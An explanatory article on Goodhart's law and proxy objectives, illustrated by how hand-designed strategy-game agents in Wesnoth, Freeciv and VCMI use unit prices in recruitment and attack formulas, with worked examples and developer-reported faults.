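# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives in simple hand-designed agents: valuing units by their price

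## Goodhart's law, proxies and why game agents use prices

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people use it for control or as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to school tests, hospital statistics and artificial intelligence. Computer strategy games offer a small, easily inspected case of the same family of problems. Many programs that play these games judge a unit (a single piece, such as a soldier, ship or tank) by what it costs to buy. They can easily read a unit's price but not its contribution to winning, and the two can differ greatly.

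Here, an agent is a program that takes in the game state and chooses an action. A hand-designed agent uses decision rules and numbers that people wrote, rather than ones learned from data. The true goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, usually to win. An agent can seldom calculate how much a move helps it win, because the result may come hundreds of moves later and depends on what the opponent does in between. So the designer supplies a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent uses or maximises in place of the true goal. The proxy is usually part of an evaluation function, a formula that scores each position or action so that the agent can compare them. A very simple evaluation function adds up the prices of the agent's surviving units and subtracts the prices of the enemy's.

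Optimisation pressure is how hard someone or something searches or selects for a high proxy score. An agent that picks the best of three attacks applies little pressure, but it would apply far more if it used the same formula to examine a million sequences of moves. A designer who tries five hundred settings and keeps the highest-scoring one also adds pressure.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

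In the early 1970s many central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, because they wanted to control inflation and could not do so directly. Each picked a monetary aggregate (one way of counting the money in an economy) that had until then moved closely with national income.

In the memoir *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart describes working as an economist at the Bank of England and estimating how much money people in the United Kingdom would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable both for a narrow count of money and for a broad count that included interest-bearing deposits, and the broad count became the preferred one. The Bank used the result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone could replace them. After the new regime began in 1971, banks competed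 hard for deposits and broad money rose sharply in 1972 and 1973. Goodhart's equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years, though the one for narrow money held. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime.

Established equations also became unreliable in most other developed economies, and the worst was almost always the one for the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), Goodhart turned this into a mock law: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people rely on it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and recalls that an oil shock and a property boom had disrupted the same years.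 He also gives a second wording that leaves out "tend to", which fits the evidence less well than the first.

Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist and social scientist, made a similar claim about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests that he probably did so before Goodhart. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) quotes a version in which using an indicator more heavily for social decisions exposes it to more "corruption pressures" and makes it more likely to distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which made the scores a poor measure of learning and also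 distorted the teaching.

The most widely known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about audit in British universities and drew on a line by Keith Hoskin. Braganza suspects that Strathern's phrasing permanently attached Goodhart's name to the idea.

The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities, which can fail even if nobody falsifies a figure. Campbell's is about people under pressure, with more corruption the more a measure is used. Strathern's mentions neither the cause nor the amount of use, which makes it easy to remember and easy to over-apply. Her own example shows yet another problem, that once everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the grade no longer distinguishes one student from another.

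A unit's price is normally a fixed number in the game's data. An agent that hunts knights does not change the price of a knight, so there is no obvious way for the figure itself to become corrupted, which was Campbell's worry. The relation between price and winning can still fail, which is closer to Goodhart's original subject. This can happen without any cheating. Braganza points to artificial intelligence research showing that purely statistical effects, present in any process of optimisation, can cause it.

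### Why designers reach for the price

Braganza explains that proxies exist because decisions require someone to rank options on a single scale. An agent that can attack either an archer or a catapult has to compare the two, and it can do so immediately by looking up their prices. Every unit has a price in the same currency, including any units a designer adds later. Manheim lists cost, availability, immediacy and simplicity among the desirable properties of a metric, and price does well on each. Manheim also warns about the temptation to settle for whatever is easy to measure.

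Another advantage of price over most easily available numbers is that somebody set it while trying to make the unit worth its cost. For example, in *Rules of thumb for estimating unit power*, a forum thread about the turn-based fantasy strategy game *The Battle for Wesnoth*, a user named MB, who was scripting an agent for a scenario, asked whether each level a unit gains makes it, say, twice as strong. Spannerbag replied that Wesnoth's units are in theory configured to have about the same combat effectiveness per piece of gold, so two sides with equal starting gold should have a more or less balanced battle. Spannerbag therefore considered comparing costs "a workable starting point", though not an exact metric, and said many other factors also mattered. A third user recalled that the game's own AI uses gold cost to estimate a unit's importance.

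This argument is reasonable, and price is a decent choice for a designer with only a week to write an agent. If the prices are well balanced, equal spending buys roughly equal armies. But this describes units in general, across many maps and battles, before anyone knows where the units will stand. When the agent chooses an attack, it has to judge the value of destroying a particular unit on a particular square at that moment, and that value can be very different from the unit's price even when the price is exactly right for buying it.

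### The knight and the scout

In an invented example, an agent has a 50% chance of winning and can make one attack this turn. Option A is to attack a knight priced at 40 gold. The attack succeeds half the time, and killing the knight would raise the chance of winning to 55%. Option B is to attack a scout priced at 15 gold. This attack succeeds 80% of the time, and killing the scout would raise the chance of winning to 90%, because the scout is blocking the only route to the enemy leader. If either attack fails, the chance stays at 50%.

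| | Option A: knight | Option B: scout |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | 40 gold | 15 gold |
| Chance of a kill | 50% | 80% |
| Expected price destroyed | 0.5 × 40 = 20 gold | 0.8 × 15 = 12 gold |
| Chance of winning after a kill | 55% | 90% |
| Overall chance of winning | 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |

An agent that maximises the expected price of the units it destroys picks A, which scores 20 against 12 for B. An agent that maximises its chance of winning picks B instead, because B wins 82% of the time and A wins 52.5%. Using the proxy therefore lowers the first agent's chance of winning by 29.5 percentage points in a single decision.

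The price-based agent weighs its odds correctly, but it wrongly assumes that a unit's price reflects how much killing it improves the chance of winning. Killing the knight adds 5 percentage points to that chance, or an eighth of a point per gold piece. Killing the scout adds 40 points, or about 2.7 per gold piece, which is about twenty times as much. The agent would pick B only if the scout cost more than 25 gold, and no sensible designer would charge that much for a scout.

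If the scout instead stands in an open field where it blocks nothing, and its death adds to the chance of winning in the same proportion to price as the knight's, that death adds a little under 2 points. Option B is then worth 1.5 points on average against 2.5 for option A, so choosing by price gives the right answer. An agent that values units by price can therefore play sensibly for many turns and then lose a won game through one bad choice. A designer who watched only the ordinary turns would have no reason to distrust the formula.

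### Faults that look alike

Proxy failure is any case where acting on the proxy serves the true goal less well than the proxy indicates. The knight and the scout are one such case, which is easy to confuse with others that have different causes and need different fixes.

**In the example, the proxy was wrong from the start.** *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how learning systems gain high reward in ways that do not serve the true goal, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Price is misspecified in this sense because it ranks the knight above the scout, although the scout is more useful for winning. The agent made the mistake while comparing only two options, with nobody trying to fool it, and a faster computer with the same formula would have made it sooner. The repair is a better measure, such as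 one that accounts for the scout's position.

**The proxy can fail when an agent searches many plans.** Suppose that price is a decent guide among the dozen attacks a simple agent considers. An agent that examines a million plans may find a rare one that destroys enemy units worth an enormous amount of gold but leaves its own leader undefended. The formula counts only gold, so it ranks that plan first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which people optimise a useful metric until further optimisation does nothing or does harm, and sorts it into several formal kinds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical version in which an agent of limited ability can still improve on the present state of affairs with an imperfect proxy, but a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe.

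But harder search does not always make the outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect depends on extreme values. If these are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy between proxy and goal, optimisation stays useful. As they become relatively more common in the discrepancy, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between proxy and goal under ordinary conditions does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. Some proxies will hold up, but designers have to test them under the selection pressure they will actually face.

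**Other people learn to exploit the proxy.** The University of Bonn (2023) recounts the story of a city that paid rat catchers for every tail they delivered. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms. In a strategy game, a player who notices that the agent always goes for the most expensive unit in reach can leave a knight on a distant hill as bait and move the scouts past. The player can do this because they have learned the agent's rule, even though the knight's price and the agent's search depth haven't changed. The damage still has limits, and the University of Bonn stresses that pressure on a measure need not make it useless.

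Manheim uses slightly different categories: measures that never matched the goal, systems that promote cheating, and measures that people keep using after they stop being valid. The last category would include a price that nobody updated after a rule change doubled the unit's strength.

In practice, these faults can be told apart by what makes them worse. A wrong ranking shows up in single positions, against any opponent and at any depth of search. A breakdown under search gets worse as the agent examines more options. Exploitation gets worse as opponents learn how the agent plays, and a new opponent can manage it only by luck. One agent can have all of these faults at once. Strictly, the example of the knight and the scout does not fit Goodhart's 1975 statement, because the price was a poor guide to that position before anyone acted on it, so no regularity collapsed under pressure. Many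 writers still use the name "Goodhart's law" for all of these faults.

Several kinds of evidence can help establish how often price misleads a real agent and how much this harms its play. Source code shows which number an agent uses and at what point in its decision. Players and developers have reported particular blunders, but people are more likely to report a blunder than a sound move, so their accounts cannot establish a rate. Mathematics can identify the conditions under which price tracks fighting strength, and how optimisation affects a measure that tracks it imperfectly. The most direct test is a controlled comparison in which researchers keep the game fixed and swap one measure for another. In experiments on learning systems, researchers can also increase the optimisation pressure and observe the proxy diverge from the goal, which they cannot do with most hand-designed agents. Field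 studies examine proxies outside games, for example in automated decisions that use the cost of a patient's health care as a proxy for medical need.

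## How price enters decisions: evidence from source code

A strategy-game agent can use a unit's price to decide what to buy or to value units already on the map. When the agent is buying, the price is a real cost, because gold spent on a knight can't be spent on anything else. Once the unit is on the map, that gold has already been spent. An agent that still treats the price as the worth of keeping or destroying the unit is using price-based valuation, and price becomes a proxy for winning.

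Programmers often put both uses in the same formula. *The Battle for Wesnoth* has a clear case in its code for recalling veterans. In a campaign, a player can pay a fee to bring back a unit that survived an earlier battle. Bauer (2013), in *recruitment.cpp*, the file that controls the default agent's purchases, estimates what the veteran is worth in gold:

value = unit's price + (experience ÷ experience needed for promotion) × average price of the types it can become

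If the value is lower than the fee, the agent leaves the unit where it is. The agent is comparing a real cost, the fee, with a value that is a proxy built entirely from prices.

Suppose a unit costs 15 gold, can be promoted to a type that costs 30, and has a recall fee of 20. With no experience it is worth 15, so the agent doesn't recall it. Halfway to promotion it is worth 15 + 0.5 × 30 = 30, and the agent considers it worth recalling. Just before promotion it is worth almost 45. Once promoted, it is a 30-gold unit with no experience, so its value falls by a third to 30 even though it is stronger. This drop does little harm here, since 45 and 30 are both above the fee, but it shows that a sum of prices can track a unit's usefulness only loosely.

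Wesnoth's scoring rule for multiplayer matches that run out of time avoids the problem. According to demario, in *Questions about [event] name=time over*, each surviving unit scores its price times the fraction of its health remaining, or the price of its best promotion times the fraction of the required experience it has gained, whichever is larger. The total also includes the side's gold and five times its income. Because the rule takes the larger figure instead of the sum, a healthy unit about to be promoted scores almost the same as it will afterwards. If this total decides the match, price is part of the true goal, and an agent that hoards expensive units near the end is playing correctly.

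### How Wesnoth's default agent takes a turn

Wesnoth's default agent chooses among what its developers call candidate actions, such as recruiting, attacking, healing and capturing villages. According to the Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *RCA AI*, the agent checks which actions are possible, carries out the one with the highest score, and repeats until no valid action remains. Most scores are fixed, with recruitment at 180,000, combat at 100,000, healing at 80,000, capturing villages at 60,000 and moving towards distant targets at 20,000.

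These numbers only set an order of priority. The agent never calculates whether 20 gold would do more good as a new archer or whether a village is worth more than an attack. If its combat step finds an acceptable attack, the agent makes it before capturing any village, however useful the village would be. Recruitment comes before attacks, but the two can alternate. When the castle is full, the agent can't recruit, so it moves on to attacks. If an attack moves a unit out of the castle, the agent can recruit again and does so before making another attack.

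Designers can also give values to places and enemies. By default an enemy leader is worth 3 and a village 1, but according to the Battle for Wesnoth Wiki, these values affect only the movement step near the bottom of the list, not which enemy the agent attacks this turn. The agent therefore uses separate numbers to decide where to move and which enemy to attack, and any formula that uses price applies within a single step.

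### Choosing what to recruit

To choose a recruit, the agent first looks for the hexes (map spaces) where fighting is likely and works out how well each type of unit can defend itself on that terrain. It then simulates fights between every type it can buy and every enemy on the map. If there are fewer than five enemies, it also simulates fights against the types the enemy could buy.

For a possible recruit A and an enemy B, the program simulates one fight in which A attacks and one in which B attacks. It adds up the average damage that each does to the other, and then calculates:

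value of A = damage to B ÷ (B's maximum hit points × A's price)

value of B = damage to A ÷ (A's maximum hit points × B's price)

Hit points are the damage a unit can take before it dies. If A has the higher value, the score is A's value divided by B's. If B has the higher value, the program divides B's value by A's and makes the result negative. A score of 2 means A is twice as good as B, and −2 means B is twice as good as A.

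Dividing by A's price looks like a plain case of price as a real cost. With a fixed amount of gold, a player can buy twice as many 12-gold units as 24-gold units, so the fair comparison is damage per gold piece. But the formula can be rearranged. When A is ahead, its score equals

(share of B's hit points lost × B's price) ÷ (share of A's hit points lost × A's price)

which is the gold value of the damage A does, divided by the gold value of the damage A suffers. A rule for spending money efficiently and a rule that treats units as worth their price give exactly the same number here. The code alone can't settle which of them the programmer had in mind.

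In an invented example, A has 36 hit points and B has 48 hit points and costs 24 gold. Over the two fights A does 16 damage to B, a third of B's health, and B does 18 damage to A, half of A's health. A third of B is worth 8 gold. The score then depends on what A costs:

| A's price | Gold value of damage to B | Gold value of damage to A | A's score against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
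| 15 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 17 | 8 | 8.5 | −1.06 |
| 24 | 8 | 12 | −1.50 |

A fights worse than B whatever its price, but at 12 gold the agent still rates A higher. This is sensible if gold is the limit, since two of A cost the same as one B. It makes less sense when the castle has one free hex and the agent has plenty of gold, because space is then the scarce resource and the agent should recruit the strongest single unit.

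The table also shows a jump around zero. Raising A's price from 12 to 15 lowers the score by about 0.27, while raising it from 15 to 17 lowers it by more than 2. The jump occurs because the program writes ratios in a way that produces no scores between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 0. When two units are almost evenly matched, a pricing error of one or two gold pieces can therefore change the score more than a large difference in quality does elsewhere on the scale.

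The program multiplies each score by the enemy's current hit points, so a wounded enemy counts for less, and sums the results over all enemies. It then rescales the totals so that the best recruit gets 100. The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *AI Recruitment* gives an example for an orcish side in which the Orcish Grunt scores 100, the Orcish Assassin 88, the Orcish Archer 62, and the Naga Fighter and Wolf Rider 0.

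The agent treats the scores as target proportions for its army and buys whichever type is furthest below its share. With the orcish scores and no other adjustments, about a third of the army would be grunts. By default the program also adds a random number between 0 and 50 to every score and lowers the scores of types that belong to the same line of promotions. As a result, the agent often buys a type the formula ranks second or fourth, which reduces the optimisation pressure on the price-based score.

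The developers found that the agent plays slightly better, at least against other AIs, when it mostly recruits the units with the highest scores. Their best settings remove the randomness and change the rescaling so that an average recruit gets 0 instead of 50. The price-adjusted score therefore carries useful information. However, the Battle for Wesnoth Wiki doesn't give the number of games or the margin of victory, and an opposing AI with fixed rules can't learn to exploit a predictable army the way a person might.

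The program handles scouts separately because its simulated fights don't count a unit's speed or the villages it captures, even though villages bring in gold. It sets a target number of scouts based on the number of unowned villages. While it has too few, it adds 1,000 to the claim of every scout type, which in practice overrides everything else. Bauer notes that an older version usually recruited too many scouts, and doubles the number of villages per scout to prevent this. In the developers' tests against other AIs, the agent still played slightly better with fewer scouts or none.

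### The army ratio and the decision to save gold

Wesnoth's agent can also use price to judge who is ahead. For every unit on the map except leaders and units that can't move, it multiplies the price by the share of hit points remaining, so a 40-gold knight with a quarter of its health counts as 10. It adds up these figures for its own side and divides by the enemy's total. If the agent has allies, it also calculates a ratio for the whole team and uses the lower of the two, so that one ally doesn't stop buying units because another has done all the recruiting.

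This ratio controls an optional rule for saving gold. Under the standard thresholds, the agent stops recruiting when the ratio rises above 1.5, if it expects positive income over the next five turns. It starts again when the ratio falls below 1.1. For example, an agent with five healthy 16-gold units has a total of 80. If the enemy has three healthy units of the same kind and one with a quarter of its health left, the enemy's total is 52. The ratio is 1.54, so the agent saves. If the enemy then buys two more of these units, the ratio drops to 0.95 and the agent recruits again.

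There were good reasons to expect saving gold to help. Units cost upkeep, and a player who waits can see what the enemy buys and choose a counter to it. Saved gold can also pay for a large wave of units later, and the program has a separate threshold at which it spends everything. It stops saving when an enemy is close to the leader.

The developers tested the rule and found that it generally did not improve the agent's play. According to the Battle for Wesnoth Wiki, the rule is off by default because the tests indicated that the current agent always does best with as many units on the map as possible.

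This test doesn't prove that price is a bad measure of an army, because it doesn't separate the measure from the rule that acts on it. The ratio may have been an inaccurate measure of who was ahead, for instance because it counts a unit in a far corner the same as one beside the enemy leader. Or it may have been accurate, and the agent lost its lead by not pressing its advantage. An agent with a perfect measure of army strength could fail in the same way. Distinguishing these explanations would require keeping the saving rule and replacing the price-based ratio with another measure of strength.

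### Attacks and the aggression setting

The agent recruits a few times a turn at most, but it has to judge attacks constantly. The combat step in *ca.cpp* (Chernyi, 2009) collects the possible attacks, including combinations of several units against one enemy, and rates each one. If the best rating is above zero, the agent carries out the first unit's move and attack, then returns to the start of its loop and looks at the new position.

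The program begins to skip some of the attacks that involve more than one unit only when its list of attacks reaches 60,000 options. Choosing from a list that long applies far more optimisation pressure than choosing between a knight and a scout, though every option is an attack for the current turn and the agent doesn't search through whole games.

The rating draws on more than the target's value. The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *LuaAPI/ai* lists what the program records for each attack, including the target's value, the chance of killing it, average losses, the resources used, the quality of the terrain, how vulnerable the attackers will be and whether the target threatens the agent's leader. The forum user mentioned earlier, who recalled that the game's AI uses gold cost to estimate importance, was probably thinking of the target's value. But the field's name doesn't show how the program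 calculates that value, and the user's recollection is weaker evidence than the recruitment code.

The aggression setting controls how much weight the agent gives to damage to its own units. At 1, the agent ignores that damage, so it ranks inflicting 2 damage and taking 20 above inflicting 1 and taking none. At 0, it values its own units roughly as much as the enemy's. The default is 0.4, but attacks that involve the leader have a separate setting that defaults to −4. In the forum thread *negative ai aggression* (2024), the player white_haired_uncle asked what −4 meant, and the Wesnoth developer Celtic_Minstrel answered with a piece of the code, which multiplies harm to the agent's own side by (1 − aggression). The default of 0.4 therefore gives harm a weight of 0.6, and the leader's −4 gives it a weight of 5.

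The quoted code compares two possible combats. For each, it takes the chance that the enemy dies and subtracts the weighted chance that the agent's own unit dies. Two invented options show the effect:

| | Bold option | Careful option |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing the enemy | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of losing own unit | 40% | 5% |
| Score with a weight of 0.6 | 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 | 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 |
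| Score with a weight of 5 | 0.60 − 2.00 = −1.40 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |

The program chooses the bold option with the ordinary weight and the careful one with the leader's weight. Prices don't appear in this comparison. If the chances were the same, the program would make the same choice for a cheap spearman attacking a knight as for a knight attacking a cheap spearman, although a price-based agent should take more risks with the spearman. The program does divide by price when it recruits.

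A leader needs a separate setting because its loss usually ends the game, and no price in gold expresses that. The army ratio leaves leaders out, and the attack code gives harm to them extra weight. The weight of 5 is a rough correction, because the program can still risk the leader for an ordinary kill. An attack with a 60% chance of killing and a 10% chance of losing the leader scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which beats the 0.05 for a completely safe attack with a 5% chance of killing. In most positions a sensible player wouldn't accept a 10% chance of losing the game for one enemy unit.

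Adjusting the aggression setting also can't correct a wrong ranking of targets. If attacks on the knight and the scout are equally dangerous to the attacker, the program subtracts the same amount from both at any setting. A designer can use the setting to make the agent bolder or more timid, but would have to change how it values targets to make it choose better ones.

### Battle profit in Freeciv

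Freeciv is an open-source game in which players build up civilisations and fight one another. Cities produce units with points called shields, so a unit's price is the number of shields it takes to build. README.AI, a guide for people who work on the game's default agent, gives a formula for the value of an attack:

battle profit = shields lost by the enemy × chance of winning − shields lost by us × chance of losing

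The guide describes this as how much better off, on average, the agent would be from attacking. Suppose that an attacker worth 20 shields faces a target worth 60, and call the chance of winning p. The battle profit is

60p − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 20

which is above zero whenever p is greater than 25%. The attack shows a profit even though the attacker will probably die. More generally, the agent breaks even when its chance of winning equals its own price divided by the two prices together. Between equally expensive units this is 50%, and a 60-shield unit attacking a 20-shield one needs 75%.

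The rule is consistent if only shields matter. Suppose the agent sends one 20-shield attacker after another, each with a 25% chance of winning, and the target recovers fully between attacks. On average, three attackers die before one succeeds, so the agent loses 60 shields, which is the target's price. If the chance is higher than 25%, the agent destroys more shields than it loses on average.

The formula measures the agent's own losses better than the enemy's. If the agent loses a unit it needs, it has to spend about the unit's price in shields on a replacement, so the price is close to the actual loss. The enemy spends those shields only if it wants a replacement. The formula also counts nothing but shields, so it gives no extra credit for killing a cheap unit in a vital position, like the scout in the earlier example.

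The guide also subtracts maintenance from the battle profit for each turn of the operation. Maintenance is the shields spent to support the unit, plus an allowance for the unhappiness it causes at home while it is away. Support is price in the sense of a real cost, since the city spends those shields. At a 30% chance of winning, the example has a battle profit of 80 × 0.3 − 20 = 4 shields. If maintenance is 1 shield a turn, a three-turn operation makes a profit of 1 shield and a five-turn operation loses 1. The 25% threshold therefore applies only when maintenance is negligible.

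Finally, the agent reduces the profit of operations that take a long time and converts the result into a number called "want", which it compares with the wants for other things a city could build. For ordinary benefits, each turn of delay multiplies the value by 23/24, so a benefit ten turns away keeps about 65% of its value. Military operations have their own version of this calculation, which the guide calls "a complete mystery".

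A mistake in valuing a target can therefore affect what a city builds and what the whole civilisation researches. To choose a new attacker, the agent first picks a likely type by multiplying attack power by speed, without using price. It looks for a target for this imaginary unit and then for the type best suited to killing that target. In the guide's example, the agent starts with a Dragoon, a fast cavalry unit, and finds enemy Riflemen beside the town. It then settles on Artillery, because speed doesn't matter at that distance, and works out that a Howitzer would be better still. This raises its want for Robotics, the technology that provides Howitzers.

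The function kill_desire computes the profit estimate. According to the guide, the function also makes some further corrections, and its code for attacking several victims at once is flawed. The guide's list of things to fix includes the agent's habit of sending a horde of weak units to kill one enemy.

This guide is weaker evidence than Wesnoth's recruitment code, because it describes a program that its maintainers only partly understood. The original developer, Syela, wrote the agent in a few months with few comments and then disappeared, so later developers had to work out what the code did. Freeciv21's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a related project's manual, repeats the formulas but warns that the text is over 20 years old and that nobody has reviewed it for correctness. The formula is good evidence of how the developers understood the agent, but the current program may differ in its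 details.

### What the formulas leave out

Programmers can also use simple measures other than price. *AttackPossibility.cpp*, part of the battle AI in the open-source game engine VCMI, scores an attack by estimating how much it reduces the damage the enemy can do afterwards. It then subtracts the loss in the agent's own ability to do damage, including any harm to its own bystanders, and adds a bonus for blocking enemy units that shoot from a distance. Half of the credit for hurting an enemy depends on killing it, and the other half grows with the damage done.

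This measure accounts for things that price misses. Killing an expensive unit earns little if that unit can barely hurt the attacker. But the measure is still a proxy. Like price, it would undervalue the scout that blocks the route to the enemy leader if the scout does little damage, so replacing price with damage would fix only some of the agent's mistakes.

Reading the code makes such gaps easy to find. Wesnoth's army ratio has no term for where a unit stands, and its recruitment formula has none for villages. Freeciv's battle profit has none for what the target is guarding. The formulas as written certainly omit these things, but how often the omissions lose a game depends on the maps, the opponents, and whether another part of the program compensates. Guessing their effect from the code is risky, since the omission for Wesnoth's scouts was obvious and the agent still played slightly better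 without the correction.

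## Failures reported by players and developers

Some gaps in a formula barely affect how well an agent plays, and others are found only when somebody plays against it. Players and developers report faults by describing what happened in actual games. Some of the reported faults have nothing to do with price, and one comes from simple arithmetic.

### The unit that enemies would not attack

Units in *The Battle for Wesnoth* gain experience by fighting, and a unit with enough experience becomes a stronger type and recovers health. Attacking an enemy one point short of this promotion is therefore risky, because if the enemy survives, it will be stronger and healthier.

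In September 2014 a player called tomm reported, in the forum thread *Pebbles in the Flood*, that the computer's units would not attack Sir Gerrick, who was one point short of promotion, unless Gerrick attacked first. The thread is named after a scenario in which the player has to hold out for as long as possible. tomm posted screenshots from turns 33 and 104. Another player, beetlenaut, pointed out that holding out for more than 22 turns brings no benefit, but tomm had already completed the scenario and carried on only for fun.

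The Wesnoth developer mattsc explained that the agent attacks a unit this close to promotion only if it has some chance, however small, of killing it first. This proxy is a rule of thumb based on experience rather than price, and it applies equally to cheap and expensive units.

On most turns the rule is sensible, because the agent gives up one attack to avoid strengthening an enemy. It fails when the enemy blocks a passage, because the agent then gives up its advance as well. The rule also doesn't count how long the agent has waited, so the agent makes the same choice on turn 104 as on turn 33. Another player, tekelili, had used the trick on wide fronts, putting nearly promoted units on grass, where they defend badly, to hold lines that would otherwise have needed a retreat.

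One forum moderator called this normal behaviour and suggested changing the scenario. mattsc wanted to change the agent but did not know how. mattsc thought any decision of the form "usually you shouldn't but sometimes you should" leaves situations that an experienced player can exploit. That is probably true of any fixed rule that players can predict, if they can also easily set up the exceptional case. Here that was easy, because they only had to stop one of their units from fighting at the right moment.

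The people in the thread proposed several repairs:

- beetlenaut suggested a special rule that makes the agent attack such units early in its turn, as long as it has at least four units and another one close enough to strike the newly promoted enemy.
- Pentarctagon, the project manager, suggested a time limit, after which the agent attacks with anything if it has no other move. A player could still stall until the limit.
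- tekelili suggested randomness. If every rule plays stupidly in some positions, the designer can at least stop players from predicting which ones. mattsc had read that an AI should not base decisions on chance, but other players had agreed that unpredictability was part of the fun.
- tekelili also suggested changing the valuation itself, by counting half the expected damage to the enemy and twice the damage in return. The agent could then weigh such an attack against all the others. mattsc found the idea reasonable, but someone would first have had to rewrite the agent's scoring of attacks in the game's scripting language.

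mattsc wrote the special rule. It applies when an enemy is within three points of promotion and every available attacker would promote it. The agent needs at least four units, two of which can reach the enemy from different spaces. If any attack might kill the enemy, the agent picks the one most likely to do so. Otherwise it picks the attack that does the least damage. Damage is normally what an attacker wants, but promotion would undo it, so the agent saves its strong attacks for afterwards.

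The first version of the special rule still let a player stall, using a unit two experience points short of promotion rather than one point short. A fight gives a unit experience equal to its opponent's level. If the agent had a level-1 and a level-2 unit in reach of such an enemy, the level-1 unit could attack without causing a promotion, so the rule left the decision to the ordinary combat step, which doesn't always attack in that position.

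Wesnoth's changelog lists the new rule under version 1.13.6. The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki lists the rule's score as 100,010, just above that of ordinary combat, so the agent always evaluates it before ordinary combat. The fix therefore adds an exception and leaves the old rule unchanged.

Later in the *Pebbles in the Flood* thread, one player worried that a better AI would make the existing campaigns too hard. mattsc replied that the change only removed an exploit and did not make the AI better as such. Another player described a similar weakness: the agent never pulls back wounded or slowed units to make room for healthy ones, so a defender can deliberately leave a weak enemy alive to fill a space. The developers did not change this, partly because it was harder to program and partly because many defensive scenarios depend on it. The true goal in a campaign therefore includes a person being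 able to beat the agent, as well as the agent trying to win.

### Expensive recruits and cheap hordes

Another of mattsc's repairs was to Wesnoth's Experimental AI, an alternative to the default agent. It penalised the cost of units when it chose recruits, and so recruited almost no higher-level ones. In *Experimental AI*, mattsc (2019) added a bonus that brings such units up to a chosen share of recruits. A follow-up change set that share to zero by default to preserve the agent's earlier behaviour. A strong unit may be worth its price and still score lower than a cheap one if the formula penalises price too heavily. But a lack of expensive recruits doesn't by itself show that the agent was losing games.

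Freeciv21's manual lists, among the things that need fixing, that the agent sometimes calculates that it is profitable to waste a horde of weak units on killing one enemy. The manual gives no cause. The cause may be the battle-profit rule, which weights the shields each side could lose by the chances of winning and losing, but this is an inference.

Suppose that each attacker costs 10 shields and the target costs 80. The agent breaks even when its chance of winning is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. At a 15% chance, the battle profit is

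80 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.85 = 3.5 shields

so every attack looks worthwhile. If the target recovers fully between attacks, between five and six attackers die on average before one succeeds. That costs about 57 shields and destroys a unit worth 80. A player sees a heap of dead units for one enemy, but by the formula the agent has gained about 23 shields.

Whether this is a waste depends on facts outside the formula. The attackers might have been needed to defend a city, or the enemy might have had no further use for the target. If the true chance of winning is 8% and the agent estimates 15%, it loses about 115 shields on average to destroy the same 80. Even when the estimate is right, eight attackers in a row will fail about 27% of the time. But if the target stays damaged between attacks, later attackers have better odds, and the simple calculation underestimates the horde's value.

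The cause could also be that the function handles several victims poorly, or that the agent fails to coordinate the units in an attack, a problem also on the manual's list. A developer could distinguish these causes by recording the prices and odds behind a few such attacks. If the odds were right and the agent came out ahead in shields, the fault would lie in using shields to measure success. The manual does not mention a fix.

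### A good target with a negative score

Freeciv's developers do know the cause of another fault in the same function. mortmann (2022), in *AI likely weakened by integer overflow*, reported that the function sometimes returned a large negative number for a target that deserved a large positive one. The ticket quotes the formula:

desire = (benefit × attack − loss × vuln) × victims × 17 ÷ (attack + vuln × victims)

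Here "vuln" means vulnerability, and 17 is a fixed weight for shields. With one victim, this formula is the battle-profit rule multiplied by 17, with attack ÷ (attack + vuln) in place of the chance of winning and vuln ÷ (attack + vuln) in place of the chance of losing.

mortmann took an example from a real game, with a benefit of 7,824, an attack of 6,400, a loss of 50, a vuln of 12,544 and three victims. The part of the formula before the division comes to 2,521,766,400. The program stored it as a 32-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. A larger result wraps round and becomes negative, rather like a car's mileage counter passing its last digit. The program then divided −1,773,200,896 by 44,032 and got −40,270, when the right answer was 57,271.

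Keeping mortmann's other inputs and changing only the benefit shows how abrupt the error is:

| Benefit | Desire by the formula | Desire the program calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 6,677 | 48,768 | 48,768 |
| 6,678 | 48,776 | −48,765 |
| 7,824 | 57,271 | −40,270 |

One extra point of benefit is enough to make the agent rate a very attractive target as very unattractive. Small targets never trigger the error, so the agent handles ordinary attacks correctly but misjudges some of the most valuable ones.

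mortmann proposed two repairs. A programmer could cap the number before it overflows, which gives 48,770 in this example. That is about 15% too low but at least positive. Or the program could use a larger type of number on systems that support it, which gives the correct 57,271. The developers closed the ticket as fixed, with version 3.0.8 as the target.

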